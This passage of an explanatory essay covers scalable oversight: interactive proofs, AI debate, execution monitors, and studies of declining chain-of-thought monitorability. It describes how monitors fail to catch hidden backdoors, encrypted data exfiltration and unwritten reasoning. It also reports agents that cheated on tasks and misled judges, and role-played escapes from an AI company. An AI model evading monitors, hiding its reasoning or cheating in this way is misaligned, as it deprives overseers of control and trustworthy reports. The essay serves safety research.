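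Adi Shamir built on this method in a 1992 paper to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of questions for which a polynomial-time verifier can check a yes answer by questioning a prover. PSPACE contains every question that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is which side wins a game of Go with a limited number of turns if both play perfectly. The verifier could not work this out alone or forecast the prover's replies, but it can check the prover's answer. Like the forecaster who stays calibrated against an opponent, the verifier must hide each random draw until the other side has committed itself.

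The theorem assumes that the claim is mathematically precise. In step 4 the verifier calculated *g* at *x* = 10, although the original question involved only 0s and 1s. Suppose *g* is instead a lawyer's verdict on a contract, and *x* is 1 if the contract includes a certain clause and 0 if it doesn't. The lawyer can judge either version, but *x* = 10 doesn't describe any contract.

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) treat human judgement as an oracle, which the verifier can consult but can't look inside. They cite a 2025 proof that no kind of interactive proof works for every computation that uses an oracle. If the result depends on each of many unpredictable oracle answers, the verifier has to check them all and so saves no work.

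### Debate between two strong systems

A second strong system can solve this problem. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two agents answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A judge decides which agent gave the most useful true information, and that agent wins and the other loses.

Suppose Alice claims there are 169 prime numbers below 1,000, when there are 168. The judge can test whether a single number is prime but doesn't want to test a thousand, so Alice has to split her total, perhaps into 95 primes below 500 and 74 above. Bob knows the second figure should be 73 and says so. Alice then splits the 74 into 37 below 750 and 37 above, and Bob rejects the second 37 because the true figure is 36. After about ten splits they disagree about one number, and the judge tests it. For primes below a billion, the debate would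 need about 30 splits.

Irving and colleagues proved that a polynomial-time judge can settle any PSPACE question through debate if the debaters play perfectly. Interactive proofs cover the same questions, but Chen and colleagues point out that the debate theorem still holds when the judge consults an oracle. Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which a program acting as judge had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters competed to convince it.

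The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. To apply it to real systems, Irving and colleagues also assume that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they say must be tested in each setting. Chen and colleagues add that the two systems must be equally able and that one must be truthful. A developer can get equal ability by using two copies of one model, but copies make many of the same errors, and neither will challenge an error that both make.

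*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed the need for unlimited computing power. In its simplest protocol, one debater writes out its work step by step, the other points to a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater does little more work than it would need to solve the problem alone. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the work is, so a person might read only a few sentences of a long contract. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) reduced the judge's reading too, proving that a judge can settle any question that debate can settle by looking at a number of places in the transcript that grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

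These savings depend on someone being able to find the wrong step. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime. She divides the range of possible factors into a thousand intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob runs a quick test, which shows that the number has factors but not what they are. He knows that at least one of Alice's thousand claims is false, but to say which, he would have to find a factor. Alice may not know either, and she doesn't need to know to make her argument. Researchers call an argument like Alice's an obfuscated argument. The judge could run Bob's test in this case, but many questions have no such test.

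In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a form of debate in which Bob can win without finding the flaw in Alice's argument. He gives a probability that each part of the argument is true, and Alice has to pick a probability that she says is wrong. If she doesn't know where the flaw is, she can't reliably pick well. An honest debater then needs only about as much computing power as its opponent. But the method requires a true claim to have a stable argument, one whose conclusion survives small changes in the probabilities of its parts. An argument that needs 200 independent steps to be true is not stable, because lowering each step's probability from 100% to 99% lowers the conclusion's probability to about 13%.

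Chen and colleagues return to a single prover and make a similar assumption, that a few wrong answers from the oracle would not change the result. Suppose an assessment combines 10,000 human verdicts and would stay the same if up to 1% of them were wrong. A lying prover has to misreport more than 100 verdicts to change the result, and 500 random checks would have less than a 1% chance of missing them all. The assumption suits an overall grade for a long report, but not a search for one backdoor in 10,000 lines of code, where the result can depend on a single line.

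### Stopping a run before the forbidden step

A monitor can often check its target by watching what the target does, without needing a proof or an argument from it. In 2000 the computer scientist Fred Schneider analysed monitors that follow a program's steps and end the run if the next step would break a rule.

To enforce the rule that a program must not send any message after reading a confidential file, a monitor has to record only whether the program has read the file. It lets every message through until then, and afterwards stops the program at its first attempt to send one. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can determine for every program whether it would ever break this rule, but the monitor only has to check the next step. It needs no more memory to do this for a frontier AI agent than for a very simple program.

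Schneider showed that a monitor that works by stopping a program can enforce only rules that the program breaks at a definite step, with the run up to that step being enough to establish the violation. This excludes rules such as "eventually answer every request". The monitor must also see each step before it takes effect, and the program must be unable to bypass the monitor. Stopping the program must also be safe, and it may not be if the program is halfway through moving a database.

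The main limit on monitoring AI agents is that the monitor must recognise a violation from what it sees. If the rule is never to send customer records outside the company, a monitor can block a message that contains a list of names, but it can't tell whether an encrypted attachment contains the same list. The developer could forbid all encrypted attachments, which the monitor can recognise, but this would block some harmless ones. A similar fix isn't available for a rule such as "never write insecure code", because the monitor sees the code but may not understand it well enough to notice the weakness. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that a filter much weaker than the model it guards cannot catch every harmful request. Like Legg's theorem on simple predictors, this result doesn't establish how many the filter would miss in ordinary use.

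### How oversight changes as the gap grows

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how well language models oversee one another in four games. In each game, one model, called Houdini, tries to defeat oversight, and another, called the Guard, tries to prevent this. The paper compared each model's results with its general ability, using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The ratings follow the Elo system from chess, in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about 91% of the time.

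From these results they estimated how often oversight would succeed against a target 400 points stronger than the first Guard. They allowed intermediate models, each overseeing the next, and chose the number of steps that gave the best chance of success.

| Game | Houdini's aim | The Guard's aim | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Convince a judge of an assigned answer | As the judge, pick the right answer | 51.7% |
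| Mafia | Stay hidden as the killer among five villagers | As the villagers, vote out the killer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a malfunction in a working program | Flag the program as suspicious | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from an AI company in a role-played scenario | Prevent the escape | 9.4% |

A judge who guesses in Debate is right half the time, which makes the figure for Debate look much better than the other three. All four estimates fall as the gap grows, with Debate approaching 50%.

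The estimates depend heavily on straight lines that Engels and colleagues fitted to their results. In their Backdoor Code matches, even the strongest Houdinis didn't significantly exceed a 50% success rate against the weakest Guards, so the estimate of 10.0% must rely on extending the lines to stronger models. That estimate may be too pessimistic. More capable Houdinis won more often because more of their backdoors worked, and the working ones were no harder to detect. Once nearly all of a model's backdoors work, it can't improve further in that way. But the backdoors were simpler than real ones, which can be spread over several files, and better-hidden backdoors would make the Guard's task harder.

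The slopes of the lines, which show how much general ability helps each side, are more informative than the four percentages. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped Houdini much more than the Guard. In Debate, on a set of questions about common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at persuading the judge. If that pattern holds for stronger models, a developer relying on a weak judge would benefit more from improving the judge than from restricting the debaters.

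The weakest monitors seem to gain the least from debate, although it is meant to help judges that could not manage alone. *No One Monitor Fits All*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR conference on machine learning, compared five ways of monitoring AI agents, including interrogation and debate, with five models as monitors. It scored the monitors on how well they separated bad runs from good ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-5 did well just by reading the agent's record. GPT-4o's score rose by 0.31 with "blind" debate, in which the judge sees the debaters' arguments but not the record. The weaker GPT-4o-mini improved less, whichever method it used.

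Blind debate had the highest average score across all the models, so giving a judge more information can make its judgments worse. On tasks where the agent had cheated to get a high score, the agent's reasoning sometimes misled the judges. The theorems about debate don't allow for this, because their judge is an algorithm that always checks the last step correctly. A real judge needs enough skill to follow the arguments and resist the bad ones, and GPT-4o-mini may not have had enough.

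A developer can also narrow the gap by changing the model being monitored. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger model that reasons briefly. The smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more computing power in total.

### How much the target writes down

Strong language models have so far written out much of their reasoning, which gives monitors a large advantage. A monitor may understand a written plan that it could never have devised. This advantage shrinks as models learn to solve harder problems without writing anything down.

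AISI asked models to solve mathematics problems without showing any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty, and skill at mathematics may not carry over to planning something harmful. Still, monitoring can no longer rely on an agent having to write down every calculation of that difficulty.

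In November 2026, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* traced part of the change to ordinary progress. Models that predicted text better after their initial training could solve more problems without written reasoning, and some changes in model design had the same effect. OpenAI therefore expects its models' reasoning to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

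A model can be harder to monitor than its predecessor and still be safer in other respects. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but better at staying within its authority. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is encouraging, but a low number of flags is weaker evidence of good behaviour when a model is harder to monitor, because the monitor may have missed more.

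AISI had expected some decline. In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues concluded in *Loss of Oversight*, a report based partly on 25 expert interviews, that the foundations of current oversight were likely to erode unless someone intervened. Seven months later, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than expected. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI still considers monitoring useful when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning.

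When an agent stops writing down its reasons, the effect on a monitor depends on the rule it enforces. The monitor can stop the agent from sending messages after reading a confidential file just as well as before, but it loses some of its best evidence for deciding whether the agent weakened a program deliberately or by mistake.

### Does the checker's advantage last?

Nobody has yet shown for which practical tasks a weak monitor remains effective as the models it checks get stronger. Researchers could test this by having the same monitor check the work of increasingly capable models. The tasks should range from computer-verifiable mathematical proofs and programs with good tests to programs with hidden backdoors and long reports that call for judgement. For each kind of task, researchers would measure how much bad work the monitor catches when it is set to reject a fixed share of good work.

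Stronger models tend to make fewer and subtler mistakes, so the researchers should also plant the same flaws in every model's work. If the monitor catches fewer of the planted flaws as the models improve, the work around them has become harder for it to check. If it catches the planted flaws as often as before but misses more of the models' own mistakes, those mistakes have become harder to spot.

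The success rate should stay level across targets for computer-checkable proofs, since the checking program applies the same rules no matter who wrote the proof. The outcome is much less certain for backdoors and reports. A level rate over a wide range of targets would be good evidence that a weak monitor can oversee strong agents on that kind of task. If the rate fell, the researchers could repeat the test with two of the strong models debating each flaw in front of the monitor. If debate restored the rate even for a very weak monitor, GPT-4o-mini's poor results would reflect the particular methods used rather than a general limit on weak judges.
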